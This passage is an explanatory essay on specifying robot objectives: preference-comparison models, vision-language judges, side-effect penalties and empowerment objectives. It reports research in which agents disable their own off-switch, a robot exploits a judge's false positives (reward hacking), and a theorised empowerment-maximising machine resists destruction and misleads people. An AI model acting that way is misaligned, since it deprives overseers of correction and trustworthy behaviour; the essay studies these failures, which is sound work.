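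The rewards are unknown at the start, so a neural network estimates them. Each comparison a person makes adds a penalty of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability, computed from the estimated rewards, that the person would choose the clip they chose. If that probability is 27%, the penalty is 1.31, and raising it to 73% would reduce the penalty to 0.31. Training adjusts the rewards to reduce the penalties. Meanwhile, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the robot on the current rewards, and its new behaviour supplies new clips to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, and an experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

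Each answer only puts two clips in order, so the formula estimates the gap between them largely from how inconsistent people's answers are. If people choose one clip over another 73% of the time, the gap is 1, and if they do so 98% of the time, it is 4. Perfectly consistent answers would reveal much less about the gaps. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, since they sometimes slip even when the difference is enormous. They left out pairs that people couldn't compare, but the learned reward still scores those clips, so it ranks them even when a person said they couldn't.

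Developers of language models later adopted the method, with people comparing written responses instead of clips of movement. Other researchers have used comparisons to repair an existing reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the example of a traffic controller that earns reward for high average speed and learns to make cars block the slip roads onto a motorway. The paper's method learns a correction to add to the written reward. It compares paths from a program trained on the current reward with paths from a reference policy, such as one that engineers have used before. Where the written reward puts two paths in the wrong order, the method tends to lower the score of the worse path instead of raising the score of the better one, because most faulty rewards score some behaviour too highly.

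On a set of tasks known for faulty rewards, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the answers were simulated with the same logistic formula that the method assumes, so the tests don't show how well it works with real people. The comparisons were between whole paths instead of short clips, partly because it is unclear what people are comparing when they see only a clip.

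### What a person compares

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination. In one clip it moves from 10 steps away to 8, and in another from 3 steps away to 5. Both clips last two steps, so each has a total reward of −2, and the formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. But most people would probably prefer the first, in which the van moves toward its destination.

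Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare clips by *regret*, meaning how much the van loses relative to the best course it could have taken. If $V^*(s)$ is the best total still obtainable from state $s$, and every move has a predictable result, then

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \bigl[G + V^*(\text{end})\bigr].$$

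The first clip has a regret of $-10 - (-2 - 8) = 0$, because the van made no mistakes. The second has a regret of $-3 - (-2 - 5) = 4$, because two steps in the wrong direction take two more to undo. With lower regret treated as better, the logistic formula predicts that about 98% of choices will favour the first clip.

A person might also care only about when the parcel arrives. The van in the second clip can still finish seven steps after the clip began, against ten for the van in the first, so this person would prefer the second clip. The reward is the same in all three cases:

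| What the person compares | Clip from 10 to 8 | Clip from 3 to 5 | Predicted choices of the first clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward during the clip | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Regret | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| Best possible total from the start of the clip | −10 | −7 | 5% |

A program can learn the wrong reward if it is wrong about how people compare clips. If it assumes that people add up the reward in each clip, adding the same amount to every step doesn't change its predictions for clips of equal length. A reward of +1 per step also makes the two clips equal, but a van trained on it would get the most reward by never arriving. Researchers often avoid this by making every run last the same number of steps, so that the van can't get more reward by taking longer. Knox and colleagues proved that an unlimited number of answers based on regret determines which policies are best, while answers based on summed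 reward may not.

Risk causes a similar problem. Suppose the van can take a safe road worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking because it gains half a point on average, but if the prize were 9, it would lose half a point on average. Someone who compares results and never makes a mistake will rank winning first, the safe road second and losing last in both cases, so a program can't learn from their answers whether to gamble. Someone who compares decisions will prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses, and the safe road when the prize is 9, so their answers include a judgement about risk.

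To find out which comparison people make, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a game in which a van crosses a grid. Players gained $50 for arriving, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and lost $1 or $2 for each step, depending on the road surface. The participants then compared short clips. After excluding participants who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average penalty per answer was 0.57 when predicting from regret and 0.62 when predicting from summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

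Regret described people better than summed reward, but neither predicted individual answers well. The regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57%, compared with about 54% for the summed-reward model, although answers of "same" limited how well any such model could do. When there were few answers to learn from, assuming regret more often produced a reward that led to near-perfect driving, but with large samples both assumptions always did. However, the researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without it.

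The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best course. On an unfamiliar task, someone may mark down a good path because they wrongly think a better one was available. The participants in the experiment knew what every event was worth before they judged anything. The experiment therefore shows how people apply a known objective when they choose, but a designer usually has to infer an unstated objective from people's choices.

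### Changing how people judge

Instead of finding a model that fits people better, researchers can try to make people fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the same kind of van game, again after teaching people the prices. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for methods like that of 2017.)

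In the first experiment, people saw each clip's total reward or its regret while they chose, with about 40 people in each group. Their choices moved significantly towards agreeing with whichever number they saw, though nobody had told them to use it. A designer can't normally do this, because calculating the numbers requires the reward that the answers are supposed to reveal.

The researchers then trained groups of 10 people to work out either summed reward or regret. Both groups followed their training, but the reward learned from the summed-reward group's answers was comparatively poor. The researchers attribute this to gaps in what such answers can reveal. People can therefore answer exactly as a method assumes and still not provide enough information to learn the reward well. In a different game, with a spaceship and new prices, training in summed reward still influenced participants'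 answers, but training in regret did not. Working out regret is tiring, and the untrained group's answers already fitted regret fairly well.

The simplest change was to the wording of the question. One group of nine saw "Which path do you prefer?", another saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second wording moved people's answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward. The third had no significant effect on how well regret predicted their answers. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the van ended up. The only significant effect was that people judged the paths more by the decisions made.

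Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. That claim is reasonable in a game where the researchers set the prices. When nobody knows the person's objective, it is hard to tell whether a new wording has helped them express a preference more clearly or given them a different one, especially for movements, where people may not know their own preferences. The groups were also small, so a wording that had no significant effect in this study might have one in a larger study.

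### Stating the intent in words

A sentence such as "Keep the can away from the lamp" conveys a whole condition, which is much more than a single comparison conveys. Language models have made it possible to use such sentences directly. Some systems, including Eureka and Text2Reward, use a model to write reward code. Specification is still difficult with this approach, as the tests by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill showed.

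A language model can also infer the sentence from a demonstration. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to pack a bag by putting in a paintbrush. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might learn that paintbrushes belong in the bag, which doesn't help when the next table holds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. GIFT gives a language model descriptions of the demonstrations and of paths the person didn't prefer, and prompts it for the intent that explains the difference. The output might be "pack art supplies". When the robot meets new objects, the model judges which ones serve that intent. The robot then treats the clay like the paintbrush, treats the toothbrush as irrelevant, and uses the reward it had already learned.

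Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 new objects, comparing it with methods that matched objects by appearance, by name, or with a language model that had not been given the intent. GIFT picked the preferred path from pairs of new paths more often than any of these methods. They report that it improved on the next-best method by about 20% when packing a bag or filling a drawer, and by about 7% on two simpler tasks. Matching by name confused a toothbrush with a paintbrush, and matching by appearance did the same with a broomstick.

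A demonstration of packing a paintbrush and a sketchbook fits the intent "pack art supplies", but it also fits many odder intents. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer needs extra assumptions to infer intent from behavior. In GIFT, a language model supplies them, because it has learned from human writing what people usually want. The researchers wrote the "true" intent of each task in English and checked the model's version by how similar the two sentences were. They acknowledge that the model may describe an intent too broadly or too narrowly. If the person had meant only painting supplies, for example, packing the clay would have been a mistake.

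Another approach uses ordinary software to plan several paths and a model to choose among them. Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026), in *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion*, drew several possible paths on a picture of a room and asked vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to pick the one that matched an instruction. The best model was right on 71.4% of 126 navigation problems. It scored 74.4% when the instruction concerned distance from an object and 63.9% when it concerned the style of the path, such as "zigzag". The models were dated when the study appeared, so newer ones may well do better.

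The models often failed to identify the shortest path, which a conventional planner can find easily, and sometimes chose a colour that wasn't in the picture. They were also less accurate when they scored each path separately than when they saw all of them together. The researchers suspect that a model's scale varies from one picture to the next. If so, its scores may be usable for choosing within a set of paths but not for reinforcement learning, which adds up or averages scores across occasions.

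### How well models judge robots

A robot that learns by trial and error may need hundreds of attempts judged, and using a model is cheaper than using a person. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 vision-language models score 2,831 recordings of robots from 1 (no success) to 5 (complete success). The general-purpose models they highlight were typically off by 0.7 to 1.6 points. The most accurate judge, off by 0.67, was a smaller model that the researchers had trained on 45,000 scored examples.

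They then used three different judges to train a real robot arm and tried each result 20 times:

| Source of the reward | Moves a toy monkey onto a towel | Opens a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| The specially trained model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person and the specially trained model differed by five successes on one task and two on the other, which could be chance with 20 trials. The gap between the two models on the first task is less likely to be chance, and it is consistent with the researchers' simulations, in which more accurate judges generally produced better robots.

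The special training may not carry over to other recordings. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. Three quarters of the failures had happened naturally, whereas *RoboReward* made many of its failures by pairing a successful recording with a different instruction or cutting it short. On FailBench, the specially trained model scored 0.62 for balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on successful attempts and its accuracy on failed ones, so guessing scores 0.50. The best judge, the general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Every model built specifically to detect robot failures scored lower than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

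The models' performance depended more on what they had to see than on the type of robot or task. They did well when success depended on whether an object had visibly moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks where parts had to make contact. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to call the attempt a success, and longer reasoning didn't fix this. Cropping the picture to the relevant part improved the best model by about two percentage points. Many of these errors therefore seem to come from failing to see what happened rather than misunderstanding the task.

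Newer models are good at choosing among finished attempts. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) tested 27 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best judges gave their top score to the most complete attempt in at least three quarters of cases, while a random pick would have been right in fewer than half. But none reliably detected setbacks during an attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was among the best at this, caught 36% of setbacks when it compared two moments at a time, and about a third of the setbacks it reported were real. When it saw the frames in order, three quarters of its reports were correct, but it caught only 24% of setbacks.

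In one video, a robot told to put books back knocked over the shelf. Five of the nine judges whose scores the researchers plotted lowered its score, but two finished with a higher score than before the shelf fell. General-purpose models detected dropped objects much more readily than misplaced ones, which look like progress unless the judge checks them against the instruction. None of the 27 judges could report that the camera didn't show enough, and most of those that compared two moments reported progress even when the camera showed nothing relevant.

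How much these faults matter depends on how a designer uses the scores. Picking the best of ten finished attempts requires only that the scores rank them roughly correctly. Training a robot on a score for every step gives it many chances to learn from a mistaken one. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated robot that learned to exploit a judge's false positives without ever doing the task.

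### Whether anyone needs to write the objective down

These results suggest that the original problem may not need solving. If a model understands "put the books back" about as well as a person does, an engineer can have it judge paths against that sentence without writing down what counts as a good path. The best judges already choose well among whole attempts. GIFT extended an intent to objects that the demonstrations never included, and on FailBench, broad knowledge was more useful than special training in robot failures. Better cameras and models may reduce the errors in perception.

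This would also answer part of Yudkowsky's argument that a list of verdicts leaves out the judgement behind them. A language model has learned from an enormous number of human judgements and can judge cases nobody listed. It could take the role of the firefighters in the Outcome Pump example.

But most robot studies test this ability only lightly. Their instructions have clear conditions for success, and the judges mainly have to check whether the robot met them. Few of the tests include conditions that a person would insist on but hadn't thought to mention, and hand-written objectives tend to fail on those. A model's high score on packing art supplies is therefore weak evidence about how it would weigh a family dog against a stranger's life.

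A judge of this kind also doesn't do away with the path objective. It takes an instruction and a path and returns a number, so it is itself a path objective:

$$G(\tau) = f(\text{instruction}, \tau).$$

The difference is that nobody wrote $f$ and nobody can read it. It also doesn't reduce intent to anything simpler. People's intentions entered through the writing the model learned from, the scored examples and the instruction, and again when researchers decided whether its answers were right. Lee and colleagues wrote the five-point scale and had people check the test labels, and Liang and colleagues wrote down what should earn credit in each task. The judge makes human intent convenient to apply, but it relies on people already being able to recognise what they meant.

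That is not an objection for much ordinary work. Someone who asks a friend to pack a bag doesn't need a theory of what the friend understands by "art supplies", because they can look in the bag. The same is true of a robot whose results are easy to check and whose mistakes are easy to undo.

It matters more when people can't check the result. In Christiano's example of designing a city, a planner could propose something that nobody knows how to evaluate. A model would still return a score based on how people have talked about other cities, but there would be no agreed verdict to compare it with. It also matters when people disagree. Censi and colleagues wanted public debate to settle how a car should rank one kind of collision against another. A model asked for "the safest path" would instead apply whatever balance it had learned in training, which nobody would have voted for or be able to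 look up.

A proof of safety has the same difficulty. The verifier that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose needs a specification of harm. If engineers used a model's judgement as that specification, they could at best prove that the model would rate a plan as acceptable, which would reassure them only as far as they already trusted the model. Similarly, a perfect judge of human movement could predict which of two reaches looks more natural without explaining why, so it would not show Berret and colleagues what the arm minimises.

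Judging paths is hardest when the person has no settled intent. If someone hasn't decided whether the clay should go in the bag, there is no correct answer, but a model can still give one. A friend could ask the person, whereas GIFT can't yet measure its own uncertainty or decline to answer. Amin and colleagues suggest having GIFT ask the user further questions, but the user's answers might depend on how those questions are worded.

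## Objectives that leave intent out

A robot that can't find out what someone wants might still avoid spoiling their chances of getting it. It could leave its surroundings much as they were, or try to expand what the person can do. Researchers have turned both ideas into formulas that don't specify what the person wants. If the formulas worked, a designer wouldn't have to write intent down, infer it from behaviour or ask somebody to judge.

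### Penalties for side effects

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with two errands. A robot told to cross a room quickly may break a vase on the shortest route, and a robot told to make an omelette has to break eggs. Both do something irreversible, but only the first could have avoided it. The researchers keep the ordinary reward $r$ for the task and subtract a penalty:

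$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is the *baseline* state with which the designer compares the world, $d$ measures how far the world has departed from it, and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. The designer hopes the penalty is small enough that the agent will still break eggs to make an omelette, but large enough that it won't break a vase to save a few seconds.

Their measure of departure is *relative reachability*. Let $R(x;y)$ be 1 if the world is already in state $y$, lower the more steps the robot would need to get it there from $x$, and 0 if the robot can't get it there at all. Then

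$$d(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\bigl(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\bigr).$$

This measure averages the loss of access over all $|S|$ states the world could be in. An older measure checked only whether the robot could still return to the baseline, so it gave the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced access to states with the ability to pursue goals. In *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the designer supplies a set of extra reward functions. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the robot could expect to earn under the $i$th of them after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing:

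$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The extra rewards needn't resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, reasoning that many goals depend on the same things, so a robot that stays able to pursue random goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one. Their penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage a robot from avoiding shutdown, which makes it better able to pursue almost any goal.

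Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grids. In each, the robot could do a harm that its reward didn't cover: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back in danger, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. A planning robot with AUP avoided all five harms, and as few as five random rewards could be enough. An ordinary learner caused the first three. Relative reachability, in the form they tested, failed on the off-switch and the vase. A version of AUP that had no model of the grid also failed on the off-switch. Turner and colleagues attributed AUP's success to their choice of baseline and the penalty on gains, and expected relative reachability to pass with the same choices. Krakovna and colleagues' experiments fit this, since both measures did well on their three main grids when they used the same baseline.

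Krakovna and colleagues chose the weights in those experiments using information that a household robot wouldn't have. For each grid and penalty, they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that produced the best behaviour according to the designer's true preferences, which they had written down but hidden from the robot. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large weight, at which the robot does almost nothing, and lowering it until the robot does its job. That is safer, but somebody still has to notice if the robot starts doing harm before it becomes useful.

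### Three steps or five

Suppose a robot can cross a room in 3 steps and break a vase, or in 5 steps without breaking it. Each step costs 1 point. To keep the arithmetic short, let the designer charge relative reachability once, a minute after the robot sets off, and count a state as reachable if the robot can get there in any number of steps. If a state consists of the robot's position and whether the vase is whole, breaking the vase puts half of all states out of reach and costs $\beta/2$. The robot goes round the vase when

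$$-5 > -3 - \frac{\beta}{2}, \quad\text{that is, when } \beta > 4.$$

A weight of 4 makes the vase worth two steps. Choosing that weight takes the same kind of judgement as setting the crash penalty in a driving objective, and a designer can't make it without knowing whether the vase is an heirloom or came free with some flowers.

Now suppose the owner is about to smash the vase herself because she wants the pieces for a mosaic. The robot could also hide the vase from her on its way across, which would take 7 steps in all. The table gives the score of each option, with the robot's choice in bold.

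| Set-up | Break the vase (3 steps) | Go round (5 steps) | Hide the vase (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 2 | **−4** | −5 | −7 |
| Weight 10 | −8 | **−5** | −7 |
| Weight 10, owner will smash the vase, compared with the start | −8 | −10 | **−7** |
| Weight 10, owner will smash the vase, compared with the robot doing nothing | **−3** | −5 | −7 |
| Weight 10, state omits the vase | **−3** | −5 | −7 |
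| Weight 10, state includes dust | **−12.4** | −14.7 | −16.9 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the robot takes the vase away from its owner. Krakovna and colleagues saw this behaviour in a grid with a sushi restaurant, where robots with that baseline removed a dish from the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, the robot has no reason to interfere. But most owners would want the robot to step in if a cat were about to knock the vase over, and the formula would give the same numbers in that case because nothing in it distinguishes the cat from the owner.

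Comparing with inaction can also lead a robot to undo its own work. A robot rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt sometimes put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. The *stepwise* baseline fixes this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and simulating what follows from both. This baseline assumes that doing nothing is harmless. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a robot driver would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

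The last two rows of the table concern which variables the designer counts. If the state omits the vase, breaking it doesn't change the penalty, so no weight will protect it. Counting everything doesn't work either. Suppose each square has a patch of dust that nobody can restore once the robot has stepped on it. The short route makes four irreversible changes, to the vase and three patches, while the long route makes five, all to dust. Each change halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so the penalties are $\tfrac{15}{16}\beta$ for the short route and $\tfrac{31}{32}\beta$ for the long one. Because the short route has the lower penalty, the robot breaks the vase whatever the weight.

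Oddly, the halving also makes the penalty for breaking a hundred vases less than twice the penalty for breaking one. The first vase adds $\beta/2$, the second $\beta/4$, the third $\beta/8$, and so on. Krakovna and colleagues accept that people care about access to some states much more than others, and suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. That would help with the dust and the vases, but the designer would again have to find out what people want.

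### The penalties since then

Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every state with every other, which is impractical for anything much larger than a grid. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) list three limits of the original AUP: it needs the best achievable value under every extra reward, offers no principled way to choose the weight, and guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs. They replace the extra rewards with evaluators' scores and adjust the weight after each observed failure, which still requires someone to define failure.

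According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied language-model agents' unrequested changes in evaluation rather than training. In an experiment described in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could grant favours, some of which would harm an absent team. An explicit penalty for that harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% among favours designed as traps, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. The designers had specified whom to protect, so the penalty already included part of their intent.

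### Giving a person more control

*Empowerment* measures how much control someone has over what happens next. Suppose a walker at a junction picks one of four streets at random. If the streets lead to four different places, learning the walker's choice gives 2 bits of information about where the walker will end up. If roadworks divert all four streets to the same square, learning the choice gives 0 bits. An assistant can raise the walker's empowerment from 0 to 2 bits by clearing the roadworks, without knowing where the walker wants to go.

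Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed this as an objective for assistants, as an alternative to inferring a person's goal. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made it practical for larger problems. Their assistant maximises

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, I(a_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\Bigr],$$

where $a_t$ is the person's action, $s^+$ is a state some time later, and $I$ is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Older definitions used the most control a person could have. Myers and colleagues use the control that the person's actual behaviour gives them, which they call *effective empowerment* and which an assistant can estimate by watching. A side effect of this choice is that someone who always takes the same street has no effective empowerment at that junction, however many streets are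 open. An assistant could raise its score by leading them to places where they choose more haphazardly.

Myers and colleagues also proved a link with what people want. If $J$ is the reward a person obtains, averaged over the goals they might have, then

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J,$$

where $\beta$ now stands for how reliably the person picks better actions. High empowerment therefore guarantees a fairly high average reward. The proof assumes that the assistant looks far enough ahead, that every state remains possible, and that the person's goals are spread evenly over all states. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) relies on the same assumption about goals. No real person's goals are spread like that, and somebody who only wants to get home may gain nothing from three more streets.

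The main test used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a program trained to imitate human players in place of a person. The average scores were:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferred reward | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

Empowerment did best in all three kitchens. But the assistant that inferred a reward was no better than random in two of them and much worse in the third, so the result is weak evidence of how empowerment compares with good inference. Overcooked also suits empowerment, because almost anything a cook might want there involves moving ingredients around freely.

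Myers and colleagues acknowledge the main danger, which is that an assistant may discourage people from choices that reduce their options. Much of what people want involves giving up options. A couple who have a child, for example, will have fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having a child for that reason.

### A coding assistant that stops early

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often start well, but then write code based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. To train an assistant to complete only what is predictable, the researchers cut existing programs at random points and had a language model estimate the probability of the text that followed. The assistant learned to suggest the longest continuation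 whose probability stayed above a threshold, and to leave the rest to the programmer.

Predictability is only loosely connected to empowerment. If a language model can predict what someone will type, typing it gives them little control over the outcome, so an assistant can type it for them. But text that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give them much control either, since an unusual variable name doesn't change what the program does. The estimate of predictability also comes from a model trained on human writing, as it did in GIFT.

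In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained model whose suggestions had a fixed maximum length. They accepted 8.1% of the assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. The assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, and they were about half as long. People may simply have liked being interrupted less, but the assistant also beat models trained to make short, fixed-length suggestions in tests with a simulated programmer, so ending each suggestion at the right point seems to matter too. All the tasks were competition problems, which have a definite right answer and bear little resemblance to most programming work.

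The training needed no feedback from people, but the researchers used some to decide how much to leave to the programmer. They chose the threshold for the study after a pilot in which participants tended to prefer it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with chatbots, suggests that training assistants to satisfy users in the short term may weaken people's control over their lives in the long term. This is a reason to pursue empowerment objectives, which are meant to capture that control, though it is unclear whether anyone can measure it outside a grid or a code editor.

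### When helping one person weakens another

An assistant can increase one person's control by reducing someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with walls and boxes. The assistant learned to help only the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and counted how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than they would have had with an assistant that acted randomly.

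| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Assistants that maximized empowerment harmed the bystander less than those that inferred a goal, particularly when the assistant was powerful. The researchers suspect that a goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it, while an empowerment assistant already models the bystander as moving at random. The assistant could also harm the bystander through inaction. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there. This counts as weakening the bystander when compared with a random assistant,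 which would sometimes have moved the box by accident, but not when compared with an assistant that did nothing.

An objective that added the two people's empowerment together helped the bystander in about half of the layouts where the bystander had lost out, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user achieved less under this objective. Yang and colleagues weighted both people equally and say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

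Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to derive those priorities from axioms. They also replace information with goals. Let $C_g$ be the chance that a person would attain goal $g$ if they had it, reduced for delay. With the setting they favour, the person's power is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,2}.$$

Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, two goals that a person can attain for certain score 1 bit, and so do eight goals with a one in two chance each. Because less certain goals count for less, the formula allows for human mistakes. An assistant that maximises the older kind of empowerment offers as many options as it can, but people choose badly from long menus. If someone is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one, the formula favours a menu of about 19 options.

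To combine people, they use

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula protects the weakest. With $\xi = 1$, two people who have 3 bits each give a total of 2. If one rises to 8 bits while the other falls to 1, the total drops to about 1, although a plain sum would have risen from 6 to 9.

Heitzig and Potham's analysis is theoretical, and they expect some uncomfortable behaviour. Their machine would usually let people pause it but would try to stop them from destroying it, because destruction would permanently remove the help it gives. It might also mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them coordinate. The method doesn't require knowing anyone's actual goal, but it does require a model of how a person with each goal would act, so it still needs the planner model that made inverse reinforcement learning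 difficult.

### What counts as a possibility

All these formulas count possibilities, and the count depends on how someone has divided the world into states. A person with ten working light switches can set them in 1,024 ways, which is 10 bits of control, while deciding whether to accept a job is 1 bit. An assistant that maximises empowerment in these units would install the switches before helping with the job application. Describing the job in more detail, including the colleagues, the commute and the next twenty years, would reverse the result, but only someone who already thinks the job matters more has a reason to add that detail.

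Krakovna and colleagues give a case in which counting a person's possible futures misses a change entirely. If a robot replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, a customer may have as many possible futures as before, even though they can no longer eat the sushi.

Turner and colleagues' random rewards are the best answer available to this. If most goals depend on the same few things, an imperfect list of goals will still protect what matters. For example, most goals depend on the off-switch, because shutdown affects a robot's ability to do almost anything. But the rewards were random functions of a state that the designers had written, in a grid with little to record except the robot and the object at risk. If the state described a room in enough detail to include its dust, most random rewards would concern the dust. Turner and colleagues suggest that in more complicated settings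 the extra rewards should be somewhat relevant to the task, such as handling vases or keeping the floor clean. Heitzig and Potham likewise list the choice of possible goals and the level of detail in the world model among the ways their approach could go wrong.

### Values in somebody else's model

It is hard to settle the list of variables by asking people what they care about. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, explains why in *The Pointers Problem*. He imagines a machine that shows him pictures of possible worlds for him to rank. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. Unless the machine already classes the genocide as important enough to show him, he won't notice it and will rank that world equal to an otherwise similar one, even though he would prefer the world without the genocide.

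What a person values is a *latent variable*, something they believe in but don't directly observe, such as other people's happiness. A machine that optimises the person's rankings will optimise their impression of the world, and as *The Pointers Problem Distilled* notes, suffering they can't see would then count as no suffering at all. To do better, the machine has to find the thing in its own model that corresponds to what the person means. There may be no such thing, because the person's model of the world might be wrong or might divide things up differently from the machine's.

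Suppose the owner of the vase values it because her grandmother made it. The robot breaks it, buys an identical one and puts that on the stand. Every variable a camera could measure has its original value, so a side-effect penalty built on those variables is zero. The owner has still lost something, because her model of the world includes the vase's history, which the robot's model may not represent. A safety specification written over a world model has the same problem, because it can only forbid harms that the model represents.

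In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers a machine whose goal refers to the objects in its current model of the world, and which then adopts a better model. If the new model contains different objects, the old goal may no longer be well defined, and the machine can't plan until this is resolved. For example, a robot told to keep a vase whole might move from a model made of objects to one made of atoms, in which no variable is called "vase". Many rules for picking out the right atoms would give the same answer for an intact vase or a heap of fragments, but different answers for a vase with a glued handle. De Blanc argues that such machines need a well-defined procedure for translating goals into the new model, and evaluates some possible approaches on examples. People do something similar when they learn that tables are mostly empty space and still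 want tables, but nobody has written down how they do it.

### Shared concepts

Wentworth's own reply is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which he discusses in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). It holds that very different minds would settle on many of the same concepts, because the world makes some summaries more useful than others. The temperature and pressure of a box of gas affect things far away, but the exact position of each molecule has almost no effect on them. Any mind that predicts distant events therefore has reason to track temperature and pressure. If the same holds for vases and people, a machine's model will contain a concept close to what the owner means by "vase". That concept should survive improvements to the model, since a better model would still need it.

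Language models' success in judging robots shows that they handle human concepts well, but this is weaker support for the hypothesis than it looks. The models learned from human writing, and the hypothesis is about minds that might have learned from something else. Some human concepts may also be unique to humans, a possibility the interview discusses. And a shared list of concepts wouldn't show how much each one matters to people. Temperature is a very natural concept, but few people would want a robot to break a vase to keep a room from warming by a degree.

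### Finding the person inside the model

*Finding Goals in the World Model*, written in 2022 under Wentworth's supervision, proposes looking up a person's values in the machine's own model of the world. The machine first learns to predict its observations. A program then searches the resulting model for the part that represents a particular person, the *operator*, and infers what the modelled operator is trying to achieve. The result is a utility function over sequences of the model's own latent states, so nobody has to translate it into the model's terms. The program would also repeat the inference as the model improved, which would give it a way to handle de Blanc's crisis.

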